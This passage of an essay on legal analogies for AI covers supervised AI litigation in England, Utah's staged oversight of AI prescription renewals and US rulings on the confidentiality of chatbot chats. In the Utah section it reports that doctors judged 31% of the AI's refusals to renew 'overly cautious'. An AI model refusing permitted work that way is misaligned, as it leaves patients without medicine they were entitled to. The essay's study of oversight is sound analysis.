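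Birss relied on more than a century of practice. In 1883 the House of Lords held that stationers who took wills to the probate registry for solicitors had broken no law, because every application came from a real solicitor. In 1940 it made a solicitor pay costs for misconduct in a case he had left to his managing clerk, although he was away from the office for weeks at a time. Solicitors could delegate the work but remained answerable for it, and Birss found no sign that Parliament had meant to change this in 2007.

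The level of supervision required depends on the circumstances, and the court left the details to regulators. Some steps need approval in advance. For routine work, holding regular meetings and checking a sample of files may be enough. The SRA and the Law Society, which opposed the appeal, accepted that staff could issue simple debt claims without a solicitor knowing about each one, provided they followed detailed flow charts that told them what to do and when to ask for help.

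Lady Justice Andrews put the test more briefly, asking whether the unauthorised person "is in truth acting on behalf of the authorised individual". Coupland's *Mazur* (2026) confirms that there will be no further appeal of the decision.

### Applying the ruling to software

The judges did not address AI. The only software they discussed was the courts' own, such as the online system for money claims, so applying the ruling to an AI assistant is an inference.

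Much of the reasoning also applies to software. If the person who carries on litigation is whoever directs it and is responsible for it, it should not matter whether that person works through a clerk or a program. A solicitor who sets up Garfield's procedures and checks its documents is conducting the litigation, and the firm no longer needs to argue that its software is not a person. The flow-chart concession suits the fixed-rule part of the system particularly well, because that part is in effect a flow chart written in code. The concession is less suited to the language model, which composes wording that no solicitor set out in advance.

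The comparison with a clerk fails when the solicitor has control in name only. CILEX accepted that a solicitor on a year's sabbatical would not be taking responsibility for cases run by staff. Staff who took over that responsibility would be committing an offence. Their employer could also be guilty, but only if an employee had committed an offence. If software ran the cases instead, no employee would have committed one, so the employer would not be guilty either. Courts also read these offences narrowly because they can lead to prison, so a judge is unlikely to interpret "person" to include a program.

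Under Sheldon's ruling, an unauthorised employee who took the key decisions in a case broke the law even if a solicitor supervised them, while a program that took the same decisions was arguably outside the Act. The Court of Appeal lifted the ban on supervised employees taking those decisions, but an unsupervised clerk can still be prosecuted, unlike an unsupervised program.

Two other rules narrow this gap. A company is a legal person, and in *Ndole Assets v Designer M&E Services* (2018) the Court of Appeal held that an unauthorised company could not lawfully serve a claim form for a client who had no solicitor. A company that sold fully automated litigation without a licence might break the law in the same way, though it could argue that its customers were using a tool to run their own cases. The gap is therefore widest inside authorised firms. The SRA's rules allow such a firm to carry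 on reserved work only "through a person who is entitled to do so". A firm that left the decisions to software would arguably not be working through such a person, and the SRA could discipline it even if nobody had committed a crime.

### How much one solicitor can check

Garfield's named solicitors are responsible for everything the assistant produces, so a wronged client has someone to claim against and an insurer to pay. This responsibility does not guarantee that anyone was in control when the assistant acted. The Court of Appeal also expects proper direction and supervision, which take time.

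One solicitor can probably keep up with the checking at Garfield's present size. Slaughter and May's *first court case win for ai powered law firm* gives Garfield's own figure of more than 600 claims started in just over a year, or about 12 a week. If each claim took half an hour to check, that would be six hours of checking a week, and ten times as many claims would take 60 hours.

The assistant could prepare more claims in a day than a solicitor could check. For a Channel 4 documentary, it competed with a trainee solicitor to prepare a claim for a builder owed £4,500. Legal Futures reports that the trainee took four hours and the assistant less than ten minutes. At that speed, a single copy running day and night could prepare at least 144 claims a day, while a solicitor who spent ten minutes on each could check 48 in an eight-hour day.

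The price also limits how much checking the firm can do. Garfield charged £100 before VAT, and the trainee's time cost £225 an hour, so 27 minutes of checking at that rate would use up the whole fee. The real limit is somewhat higher, because a firm pays its solicitors less than it charges for them. The trainee's supervisor, who did not know who had written which documents, preferred the trainee's because they contained more information. She called Garfield's version "a good attempt" but thought a judge "would have to ask quite a few questions". This was only one comparison, but missing information is easy to overlook in a quick check, because the reviewer has to know what should be there.

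Young told Legal Futures that he would recruit more solicitors if he could no longer keep up with the documents, and would add automated checks to the human ones. Recruiting keeps a solicitor in control, but costs more as the number of claims grows. Automated checks should work well for names, dates and sums, which a program can compare with the invoice. They are less likely to detect that the debtor has a good defence, especially if the checking program uses the same model as the assistant.

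The firm could also check less. Debt claims are a standard example of routine work, for which the Court of Appeal thought sampling might be enough. Legal Futures' *SRA rewrites supervision guidance after Mazur ruling* reports that the regulator now accepts supervision through systems that refer unusual matters upwards. An assistant that fabricates confidently is bad at recognising unusual matters, so a fixed rule, such as sending every defended claim to a solicitor, would be safer. Young puts defended claims at 2% to 5% of all cases, which would be 120 to 300 a year out of 6,000. In the remaining cases, neither a solicitor nor an opponent would test the documents, and some debtors fail to respond because they do not understand the claim.

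The SRA announced closer oversight for Garfield's launch but did not say how accurate the system must be before it would relax that oversight. Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals, by contrast, reduces human checks in stages.

### The trial at Wandsworth

Garfield won its first trial on 14 May 2026, at Wandsworth County Court. Tamires Camal Taquidir, a freelance HR consultant, claimed £7,000 in unpaid fees from a hospitality business, which counterclaimed. According to Foot Anstey's *Garfield AI’s first court victory*, the assistant helped prepare the letters, witness statements and trial papers. A barrister, Dominic Li, argued the case at a three-hour hearing. The judge awarded the full £7,000 and dismissed the counterclaim.

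The assistant's documents were evidently good enough for a contested hearing where both sides had barristers. Legal Cheek reports that Li called them "more than sufficient for the purposes of this trial" and that Taquidir's fees were around £400. At that price, a business can afford to pursue a debt it might otherwise write off. Foot Anstey expects more low-value claims as a result, which would mean more documents to check.

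The win is weak evidence of the assistant's general reliability. It is a single case, the claim may have been strong, and Li did the advocacy. Young also says he spends the most time checking defended claims, so the result is a poor guide to the many uncontested ones. A judgment about unpaid fees also does not settle whether software may conduct litigation.

Reports also conflict on how closely a lawyer supervised the preparation. Robbie (2026) writes in *AI law firm wins court case in legal profession first* that no lawyer oversaw the work before trial, but Young had said the previous autumn that a solicitor checked every document. Young's account is more likely because it is first-hand and fits the safeguards the SRA described. If it is right, the preparation was the kind of ordinary delegation the Court of Appeal had approved six weeks earlier.

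## Staged supervision in medicine: Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals

In Utah, an AI system that renews prescriptions must pass through set stages of human checking before it works largely alone. Doctors check the first 250 patients' renewals before a pharmacy receives them and the next 1,000 afterwards. From then on, they check only a sample. The comparison with a trainee goes further here than in *Ayinde*, because the system starts under supervision and gains independence as its record grows.

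### The agreement with Doctronic

US law generally reserves prescribing for licensed professionals. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, created in 2024, can make limited exceptions. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* describes agreements, made jointly with an industry's regulator, that adjust how a rule applies to one AI product for a limited, supervised period. In October 2025 the office and the state's Division of Professional Licensing signed such an agreement with Doctronic, a health technology company, and announced it in January 2026.

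The trial's terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which all the parties signed despite the word "Draft" in its title. A patient proves her identity and photographs the label of her current medicine. The system compares the label with pharmacy records held by Surescripts, a US prescription network, and asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies and recent changes in her health. It can then renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, at $4 per renewal, but it cannot start a new drug or change a dose.

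The original list has 192 entries, from vitamins and paracetamol to antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says in its *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) that the list excludes controlled substances, injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The last exclusion is incomplete, because in the same memo the office proposes blood tests for patients on four drugs that were on the list, the diuretic chlorthalidone and three drugs that prevent clots. The office also wanted to remove flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats.

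The system must refer a case to a doctor if pharmacy records show a newer prescription with a different dose, if the case is complex or falls outside clinical guidelines, or if the information conflicts. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor. Software can easily detect a mismatched dose, but it is harder for the system to detect when a case is too complex for it, and a patient who feels well has little reason to ask for a doctor.

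### A residency for software

In Phase One, a doctor licensed in Utah reviews each renewal before the pharmacy receives it. In Phase Two, doctors review every renewal after the system issues it. In Phase Three, they review 5–10% of renewals each month, along with a quarterly analysis of the cases that the system referred to humans.

Doctors train in much the same way. A medical resident treats patients under supervision and earns more independence over several years. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical licensing board, draws the same parallel. It describes one possible model for regulating clinical AI that includes a state-monitored "digital residency".

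The comparison is a sound starting point. Under it, independence depends on results with real patients, which a developer's own tests cannot replace, and checking is heaviest where the least is known. Renewals of common drugs are a sensible first task because a clinician has already chosen the drug and the dose.

The agreement lists things to measure, such as how often doctors agree with the system, but does not set a pass mark. Utah was stricter with Legion Health, a company whose AI renews prescriptions for some psychiatric drugs. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, doctors must agree with Legion's system in more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000.

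The office's director can amend the plan in writing, and the phases may have changed. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) describes the first review as covering 250 requests in each group of medicines, which is considerably more demanding than 250 patients in all. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the second phase as a check on 10% of cases, but the agreement requires a check on every case.

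### What has happened since

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the trial only after it had started. In April, 11 of its 14 members urged the state to suspend it, arguing that every refill requires a fresh clinical assessment and that patients might otherwise stay on outdated treatment for months or years. State officials refused, replying in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that medical professionals had vetted the plan and that a doctor was still approving every renewal. The doctor's approval is a good defence of Phase One but not of the later phases, which were the board's concern.

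About three months into the trial, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Outside testers had found potential weaknesses in how the system handled deliberate attempts to mislead it, but the office thought typical users were unlikely to be harmed. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

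Fierce Healthcare reports that in the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, they wanted more information, and a second doctor looked at the case. Agreement rises to 97% if approval by either doctor counts. This method can only raise the figure, because no second doctor reviewed the renewals the first had approved. The doctors also worked for Doctronic, though the state has since started an independent review. If the two companies measure agreement the same way, neither figure would meet the 98% that Utah requires of Legion.

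The trial was still in Phase One after about seven months. Doctronic handled 2,317 requests between January and September, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them, about a quarter, according to state data that Nonalgorithmic cites from the broadcaster KUER. That is well below the 72% in the earlier results. Perhaps many requests fail at an early step, such as the identity check, before the system makes a recommendation.

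The agreement was for 12 months from October 2025, with one possible extension of up to a year. Nonalgorithmic described the service as running on 19 November 2026, so the state has presumably extended the agreement. Utah also widened the programme in October by approving three more health pilots that could eventually work without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*). One new system, from Nolla Health, will write first-time prescriptions for acne, also with three stages of review (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*).

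### Proposals to license clinical AI

Some doctors and lawyers want to make the comparison formal. A 2025 article in *JAMA Internal Medicine* argued for treating clinical AI as "software as a medical practitioner" instead of "software as a medical device", the category regulators use now. Device rules suit a program with one narrow purpose, such as measuring a tumour on a scan, but a licence would suit a system that takes a patient's history and makes decisions. Licensing already provides for competence tests, supervised practice, discipline and limits on scope.

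The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a bill in Congress, would let an AI system count as a practitioner who can prescribe drugs if the state authorises it and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved, cleared or authorised it. Utah's trial has only the state's permission. The FDA said in July that it had not authorised any AI chatbots, according to the Associated Press (2026).

Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks Utah has in effect licensed Doctronic without the testing and training that doctors must complete first. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reports that he does not oppose AI prescribing but wants standards comparable to those for doctors. The subtitle of his own article, *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (Bressman, 2026), calls the state's approach "a flawed regulatory playbook".

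Others object to independent AI prescribing altogether. John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, told Fortune (2026) that medicine also takes "judgment, context, and accountability". The American College of Physicians points out that a refill request can be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse. It also says that agreement rates alone do not show a tool is safe to use independently.

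The state's best answer is that ordinary renewals are often cursory. Its May memo describes covering doctors who approve refills from a queue with little review of each one, and Utah pharmacists may already give a 30-day emergency refill of many drugs without asking the prescriber. This is a fair reason for a trial, since some patients would otherwise get a hasty check or no medicine. But the office concedes that the comparison is incomplete. A pharmacist may know the patient, and a full medical history matters most for long-term conditions.

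Licensing exams also test only a small part of what a doctor needs to know, and examiners infer the rest. That inference is much weaker for AI systems because their competence is uneven. A licence for AI would therefore need to be narrow, perhaps covering named drugs and types of patient, with evidence for each.

### What 250 clean cases can prove

Suppose doctors review 250 renewals and find no serious errors. If the true rate of serious errors is *p*, the chance of finding none is (1 − *p*)^250, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 1.2%. So at 95% confidence, the true rate could be as high as about 12 serious errors per thousand renewals. It could also be far lower, but 250 cases are too few to show that.

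If Phase Two also passed without a serious error, the total would be 1,250 cases and the upper limit on the error rate would fall to about 0.24%. At 100,000 renewals a year, that limit would still allow 240 serious errors annually. Showing that the rate is below one in a thousand would take about 3,000 cases without a serious error. Doctronic's AI completed fewer than 600 requests in nine months, so at that pace it would need almost four years.

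These limits also depend on the reviewers noticing every serious error. Doctronic's reviewers judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If a patient has developed kidney disease and does not mention it, the AI and the doctor may both wrongly approve the renewal. The office listed new kidney disease among the facts that a full health record could reveal but pharmacy records might not. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to link their records or take a free video appointment, but patients could decline both.

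The reviewed cases also have to resemble later ones. The list has about 190 drugs, so 250 patients would average little more than one per drug, and most would probably be taking the most common drugs. Reviewing 250 requests in each group of medicines would help a lot, though a rare drug could still go almost unchecked.

Phase Three would catch few rare errors. If the AI made one serious error per thousand renewals, 10,000 renewals a month would include ten serious errors, and a 5% sample would miss all ten about 60% of the time. According to the state's slides, reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. That is encouraging for ordinary cases but doesn't show how often the AI or doctors make rare, dangerous mistakes.

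### When the system changes

A doctor who finishes a residency is the same person who did the supervised work, but a company can replace the model behind its service overnight and keep the service's name. The record of supervised work then describes a model that is no longer in use.

Doctronic has already discussed a change of this kind. The reviewing doctors considered 31% of the AI's refusals to renew "overly cautious", and co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. This may be sensible, since needless refusals leave people without medicine. But the extra approvals would come from cases that the old version sent to a doctor, so the old version's record of good approvals contains almost no evidence about them.

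Doctronic also plans to update safety parameters regularly and to use clinical outcomes in training the AI. The agreement does not require the company to repeat Phase One after an update, although the office can impose further safeguards. The state's slides mention checks for "model drift" only as part of a possible long-term approach.

Software has the advantage that a company can freeze a version, which will then behave more consistently than a tired doctor. That version's record is good evidence of how it will perform as long as the drugs and patients stay similar. It would therefore make sense to grant permission to a particular version instead of to a company or product name.

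How much to re-test depends on the change. Adding a drug to the list requires testing new cases for that drug and its interactions. Lowering the approval threshold requires reviewing the cases that the new version approves but the old one would have referred. Replacing the underlying model could affect every part of the system's performance, including how it reads labels, takes a history, screens for interactions, recognises complex cases and resists manipulation, so the system should go back to Phase One for every group of medicines.

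At fewer than 70 completed requests a month, another 250 reviews would take almost four months, and a company that replaced its model every quarter would never leave Phase One. The agreement requires Doctronic to log every decision, so it could do part of the work faster by running the new version on old cases. This would show where the two versions disagree and which cases doctors should look at first. It cannot replace live review, because the patients in the old cases answered the old version's questions, and the new version might have asked different ones.

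### Insurance in place of a licence

Once Doctronic's system works alone, a bad renewal may put nobody's licence at risk. A doctor who prescribes recklessly can lose the right to practise, but the system has no licence. In the agreement, the licensing division also promised not to discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on an AI renewal, provided the doctor relied on the system and had no direct contact with the patient.

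The state can still end the agreement at any time and for any reason, which would remove the company's protection for all its renewals at once. That is a greater power than a medical board has over one doctor. But the state has to learn of a problem first, and it relies heavily on the company's monthly reports.

Insurance could serve some of the purposes of a licence. It can pay an injured patient even if a young company runs out of money, and an insurer can demand tests, raise the premium or refuse to renew the policy. Doctronic says it has a first-of-its-kind AI malpractice policy, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*. The agreement requires adequate "financial resources", but it does not require insurance or set a minimum amount of cover.

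A liability policy also normally pays only what the insured company legally owes. Doctronic's terms of service said that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped each claim at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. If a court had enforced those terms, even a policy with a high limit would have paid a patient little. In May, the office asked Doctronic to remove the malpractice disclaimer and lift the cap for renewals, and the state's slides list clearer liability terms among the improvements to the trial. The agreement preserves patients' right to sue, but TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, still finds it unclear about the company's accountability for injuries.

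Insurers have little information for pricing this risk because courts have decided very few such claims. A cautious insurer might require new tests before covering a new model, which would fill the gap in the agreement. Utah could also require these tests itself, by setting a minimum amount of cover and making it valid only for the version the doctors reviewed.

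## Tool or outsider: Heppner, Warner and the confidentiality of chats with AI

The comparison with a trainee concerns the quality of an assistant's work, but courts also have to decide whether a user's chats with an assistant stay confidential when a prosecutor or opposing party asks to see them. The chats are like pages in the user's notebook if the assistant is a tool, but like statements to a stranger if it is an outsider. On 10 February 2026, two US federal judges ruled on this question and seemed to choose different comparisons.

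### Two protections and how people lose them

In US civil litigation, each side can usually demand relevant documents from the other, and in criminal cases investigators can seize them with a warrant. Two rules let people withhold some documents.

Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to get or give legal advice. Judges read it narrowly because it hides relevant evidence. A client who voluntarily repeats the communication to an outsider normally loses the privilege.

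Work-product protection covers material that people prepare for a lawsuit, such as notes on a witness or a draft argument. It stops each side from reading the other's preparation, and it is harder to lose. It usually survives showing the notes to a friend, but not showing them to the opponent or sharing them in a way that means they will probably reach the opponent.

If a client writes down what she plans to tell her lawyer, nobody else has heard it, and the notes may be privileged. If she tells a stranger on a train, the stranger can repeat the story or testify about it, and telling her lawyer the next day does not make the earlier conversation privileged.

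### Heppner's 31 documents

Bradley Heppner, a financial executive, was charged with defrauding investors in GWG Holdings of more than $150 million. When FBI agents searched his home in November 2025, they seized about 31 documents recording his exchanges with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant. He had made them after receiving a grand jury subpoena and learning that he was the target of the investigation. They set out what he might argue on the facts and the law. He later shared them with his lawyers, who had not asked for them.

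Judge Jed Rakoff ruled from the bench in New York that the prosecutors could read the documents, and gave his reasons a week later in *United States v. Heppner* (Rakoff, 2026). He believed no US court had answered the question before.

Claude is not a lawyer, and Rakoff thought this alone defeated the claim of privilege. Some commentators had argued that typing into Claude is more like using an online word processor than talking to someone. Rakoff replied that using a word processor does not make a document privileged either, and that every recognised privilege requires "a trusting human relationship". For legal advice, that means a relationship with a licensed professional who owes the client duties and can face discipline.

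He also found that the chats were not confidential. Anthropic told users in its privacy policy that it collected their prompts and Claude's replies, used them for training, and might disclose them to third parties, including government regulators, even without a subpoena.

Whether Heppner had been seeking legal advice was harder to decide. His lawyers said he had used Claude in order to talk to them. Rakoff held that because Heppner had acted on his own, the question was whether he wanted legal advice from Claude itself, which disclaims giving any. When the prosecutors asked, Claude replied that it was not a lawyer and could not provide formal legal advice. That reply is rather weak evidence of what Heppner wanted, since he evidently got a good deal of legal discussion from Claude.

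Some of what Heppner typed had come from his lawyers and may have been privileged until then. Rakoff held that Heppner gave up any such privilege by sharing the information with "Claude and Anthropic", just as if he had told any other third party. His claim to work-product protection also failed, because his lawyers had not asked him to prepare the documents and the documents did not reflect the lawyers' strategy at the time.

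Rakoff left open one argument for privilege. He wrote that if the lawyers had told Heppner to use Claude, it "might arguably" have functioned like a highly trained professional working as the lawyer's agent. US courts already extend privilege to some accountants whom lawyers bring in to help. Bloomberg Government's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege's Fragility in AI Era* (2026) therefore suggests that businesses set up their legal chatbots as agents of counsel, and warns that the ruling's reasoning extends to some enterprise services. But a lawyer's instruction might not solve the confidentiality problem, because Anthropic's policy would have been the same. The lawyer would probably also need to choose a service with stricter confidentiality terms.

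### Warner and Morgan

Sohyon Warner represented herself in an employment discrimination lawsuit against Gilbarco. Gilbarco asked the federal court in Detroit for everything about her use of AI tools in the lawsuit, arguing that she had lost any protection by using ChatGPT. Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti refused the request in *Warner v. Gilbarco* (Patti, 2026). He wrote that ChatGPT and similar programs are "tools, not persons", though he acknowledged that people might be running them behind the scenes.

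That phrase was one of several grounds for Patti's decision. Gilbarco had filed its request 18 days after the deadline for gathering evidence, and Patti also found the material irrelevant or, at best, not worth the trouble of producing. On work product, he relied on the rule that a party gives up the protection only by disclosing material to an opponent or in a way likely to reach one. Under that rule, Warner would probably have won even if ChatGPT were a person, as long as that person had no connection with Gilbarco.

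The same court had also treated AI services as a risk to secrecy. In October 2025, it barred the parties from uploading documents marked confidential to any AI platform (Kirkland & Ellis, 2026). There would be no reason for such a ban if ChatGPT were purely a notebook. The two orders are still compatible, because the October order protected Gilbarco's documents rather than Warner's own thinking, which was the concern of the other order.

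Magistrate Judge Maritza Dominguez Braswell in Colorado followed *Warner* in *Morgan v. V2X, Inc* (Dominguez Braswell, 2026), another discrimination case brought by a man without a lawyer. She accepted that public AI systems collect users' data, but did not think this removed every expectation of privacy. She observed that almost all electronic communication passes through some company's systems, and that people with Gmail accounts have not given up all their privacy.

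Dominguez Braswell also thought the case for privacy might be stronger for chatbots than for email, because chatbots simulate empathy and invite people to confide in them. The word "tool" does not suggest this argument, which relies on the assistant's resemblance to a person. In *Heppner*, the resemblance to a conversation had counted against protecting the chat.

Archie Morgan still had to name any AI tool he had used on the company's confidential documents, because he had not shown that the name would reveal his strategy. Dominguez Braswell also barred both sides from entering such documents into an AI service unless a contract prohibited the provider from training on them or sharing them unnecessarily, and required it to delete them on request.

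### Differences that have nothing to do with the analogy

*Heppner* was a criminal case and the other two were civil. The federal civil rules protect material prepared for litigation by a party or the party's representative, so a litigant's own notes can qualify. In *Heppner*, Rakoff applied a narrower test, which protects material prepared "by or at the behest of counsel". The test comes from the Second Circuit, the appeals court above him. He also declined to follow a civil ruling that had protected a plaintiff's own material without proof that a lawyer had directed the work.

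Heppner had lawyers but acted without their direction. Warner and Morgan represented themselves, so they had no separate lawyer to direct the work. The State Bar of Wisconsin's *AI Work Product Protection for Unrepresented Individuals, Not for Lawyers* concludes that the February rulings protect, at most, people who represent themselves.

The protections in dispute also differed. McGuireWoods' *Courts Begin to Address AI's Evidentiary Issues* (2026) points out that Heppner claimed both attorney-client privilege and work-product protection, while Patti decided only work product. Disclosure to an outsider usually defeats privilege but not work-product protection, so a judge could rule for Heppner's prosecutors and for Warner without contradiction. McGuireWoods, however, finds it surprising that Rakoff also refused work-product protection.

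Calling Claude a tool would therefore not have been enough to protect Heppner's documents. It could have helped him keep privilege over the information his lawyers had given him, because copying a lawyer's advice into a private notebook does not waive privilege. It would also have helped his argument that the documents were notes for a meeting with them. For the work-product claim, where the legal test came from mattered more than what kind of software Claude was.

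None of these rulings binds courts elsewhere in the country. In *Gen-AI Functions as an Interlocutor*, Langan, Herrera and Nugent (2026) counted, as of June 2026, two federal courts that had protected self-represented litigants and one that had refused to protect a defendant with a lawyer. They doubted that *Heppner* would settle the question.

### Did Rakoff treat Claude as a person?

The lawyers Bridget Mary McCormack and Shlomo Klapper argue that the judge "anthropomorphized" Claude by making it a party to a conversation, according to a summary by Langan and colleagues. McCormack is a former chief justice of Michigan, and Klapper runs a company that makes AI for courts. They propose asking first whether the information was protected, and then whether using the technology created the dangers that the rule about outsiders exists to prevent. Those dangers are that the recipient might testify,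 be forced to hand over the information, or choose to reveal it. Claude cannot testify or decide to betray a confidence, so they would treat it like an online word processor.

Curl and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, think Rakoff reached the right result but should have stopped once he had found that Claude was not a lawyer. They argue that he treats Claude inconsistently: as software when he explains why it cannot have a professional relationship with a client, as a third party that Heppner "communicated with" and told secrets to when he turns to confidentiality, and then as a possible assistant to a lawyer.

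The inconsistency is easy to repair, because Rakoff named Anthropic as well as Claude, and Anthropic is a legal person that can store records, receive a subpoena and disclose information. The confidentiality finding can be restated, without mentioning a conversation, as a finding that Heppner sent his notes to a company that reserved the right to use and disclose them.

Another of Curl and Kshirsagar's objections applies to the restated finding. Google Workspace and Microsoft 365 have similar terms, and lawyers and clients use both for privileged documents. The American Bar Association permits lawyers to send client information electronically if they take reasonable care over security. In 2024, the Second Circuit held that Google's terms had not removed a defendant's reasonable expectation of privacy in his emails as against the government. If a privacy policy alone could defeat confidentiality,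 many ordinary emails between clients and lawyers would be at risk.

Langan and colleagues defend the ruling partly by distinguishing assistants from storage services. A storage service keeps and returns what a user puts in, but an assistant composes new replies that often resemble a person's, and some assistants retain information between conversations. They also worry that a model trained on users' chats might repeat a distinctive passage to someone else, since researchers have extracted passages of training text from several models. They suggest that an ordinary document service may not carry that risk.

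The worry about training has some basis but is weak when applied to one person's notes. Some of the strongest evidence Langan and colleagues cite involves copyrighted books, and models reproduce text most readily when it is distinctive or appears many times in the training data. A single user's chat may be distinctive, but it will rarely be repeated. They allow that the risk may be small enough to be reasonable. Their best argument, which doesn't depend on AI, is that a trial judge in New York had to follow the Second Circuit's narrow test for work product whether or not he agreed with it.

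Whether an assistant replies doesn't determine whether anyone else receives what the user types. A freely available model running on a laptop with no internet connection could reply as fluently as Claude without sending anything to a company. If someone keeps a diary in an online document, the company hosting it holds every page, even though the document never answers. If the purpose of confidentiality is to keep information from other people, the laptop is safer. The reply is relevant to the separate question of whose advice the user was seeking, because people don't ask a notebook for advice.

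### Files that never left the hard drive

Alan Tillman, who was defending himself in Kansas against a trademark claim by Airbnb, relied on a version of the notebook argument. The court's protective order set rules for each side's confidential documents. It required anyone who "intends to submit" them to an AI tool to certify in writing first that they could delete the documents from the tool, keep unauthorised people out and provide a secure environment.

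Tillman gave no such certificate. He kept Airbnb's files in a folder on his own computer and gave OpenAI's Codex access to it. Codex is an AI agent, and it worked through his ChatGPT account. In July 2026 he told Airbnb's lawyers, "Nothing has been uploaded." He conceded that Codex had reviewed an expert's report.

On 2 December, Magistrate Judge Jennifer Wieland ruled in *Airbnb v. Tillman* that giving the AI agent access to the files amounted to submitting them. *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission* (Robinson, 2026) quotes her earlier remark that she could not read the English language any other way. She barred Tillman from using AI on Airbnb's confidential material, ordered him to move the files where the agent could not access them, and made him pay Airbnb's reasonable expenses for the sanctions motion. She refused to ban AI from the whole case or to strike out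 the documents he had drafted with it.

The ruling interprets one clause of a court order, so it does not decide whether giving an AI agent access to a folder waives privilege. It does show how thinking of an AI agent as a tool can mislead an honest user. A person who opens a file in an ordinary program on their own computer has usually shown it to nobody. An AI agent can look the same on the screen even when the model that reads the file runs on a company's servers. The agent can also read files the user did not individually select, because permission to read a folder covers everything in it.

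Robinson also reports that Tillman offered to erase his own copies but acknowledged that he could not certify "provider-controlled retention or backup systems". The clause therefore called for a promise that depended partly on records he could not inspect.

### Where each comparison fails

"Tool" describes the assistant's legal position well. The assistant has no standing of its own, it owes the user nothing, and a court cannot call it as a witness. The comparison is also valuable because it preserves work-product protection. Patti agreed with Warner that Gilbarco's theory would destroy that protection in "nearly every modern drafting environment", since so much writing software now includes AI.

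The comparison to a tool fails on the facts that matter most for secrecy. Unlike a hammer or a paper notebook, an AI assistant can advise its user, ask follow-up questions and send what the user writes to its provider. Someone who thinks of the assistant as a notebook may write just as freely, and the provider may end up with a copy.

The word "outsider" fits in that the user no longer controls the information, but it describes the company behind the assistant better than the assistant. A human confidant may owe the user a duty of loyalty or confidence, remembers the conversation and can describe it in court, whereas an assistant owes no duty, cannot testify and may have no access to the conversation by the next day.

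A stored chat can be more damaging than a friend's memory of a conversation. A friend may forget, and a lawyer can question the friend about what the user meant. The chat preserves the user's exact words, including theories the user tried out and dropped. It also contains the assistant's suggestions, which a reader may mistake for the user's own ideas.

### Asking who holds the record

A judge could set both labels aside and ask what the provider can do with the chat: whether its staff can read it, how long the company keeps it, whether the company may train on it or give it to others, and whether the user can have it deleted. The court in *Morgan* already did much of this for confidential documents by making the provider's contractual duties the test. In *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals*, a court similarly barred "open-loop" AI for all the material exchanged in the case but allowed closed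 systems, according to Smith (2026) in *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals Results in Case-Specific Ban on Open-Loop AI Tools*, on the blog of Everlaw, a seller of legal software.

These questions reflect how chats come to light. A California judge has ordered the release of a mass shooter's conversations with ChatGPT (The Canadian Press, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*, 2026). Victims of the shooting in British Columbia, their families and the provincial government are suing OpenAI. The Washington Post, quoted in Slashdot's *Chatbot Conversations Can Become Evidence in Court* (2026), describes chatbots as "custodians" of intimate data that police and opponents in lawsuits can seek, though the custodian is really the company.

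Records that users keep matter too. The FBI found Heppner's chats in a search of his home, without Anthropic's help, just as it could have found a paper notebook. Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) reports another case, in which a judge held that the prompts an expert witness's team had used to select her documents were part of the basis for her opinion. Her side had to disclose them, but nobody had kept a complete set. Deleting chats may protect a user's privacy but still leave gaps in evidence that the other side is entitled to see.

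Provider access also has weaknesses as a test, because providers change their terms and users can sometimes change how those terms apply to them. Rakoff cited a policy from February 2025, while the January 2026 version that Langan and colleagues quote allows users to opt out of training. Two people could type the same words into the same assistant and have different claims to confidentiality because one had changed a setting.

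A provider's terms may also differ from what it does, or from what users think the terms mean. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* describes a proposed class action in which two users allege that OpenAI let outside companies review conversations without users' consent. The allegation is unproven, but users have no practical way to check it. If a court makes confidentiality depend on a provider's conduct, it may need evidence from the provider, even when the provider is not a party to the case.

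Whether information stayed confidential should therefore depend on who had access to it, with some allowance for what a reasonable user would expect. Access cannot determine whether the information was eligible for protection in the first place. If Heppner had used a model on a disconnected laptop, Rakoff's point about Anthropic's policy would not have applied, but the model would still not have been a lawyer, and Heppner's lawyers would not have asked for the work.

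A test based on contracts also favours people who can afford services with better terms. Dominguez Braswell acknowledged that her order would rule out most free and cheap AI services for confidential documents, and that people without lawyers probably could not afford one that qualified. She warned both sides against marking too many documents confidential. Curl and Kshirsagar see the same problem for clients who do have lawyers. Under Rakoff's reasoning, a client who uses an AI translator to talk to her lawyer might lose the privilege she would keep with a human interpreter, who charges $50 to $150 an hour for legal work. Curl and Kshirsagar would have judges consider why the client used the service and what she did to keep the information private, and would leave the companies' terms to consumer protection law.

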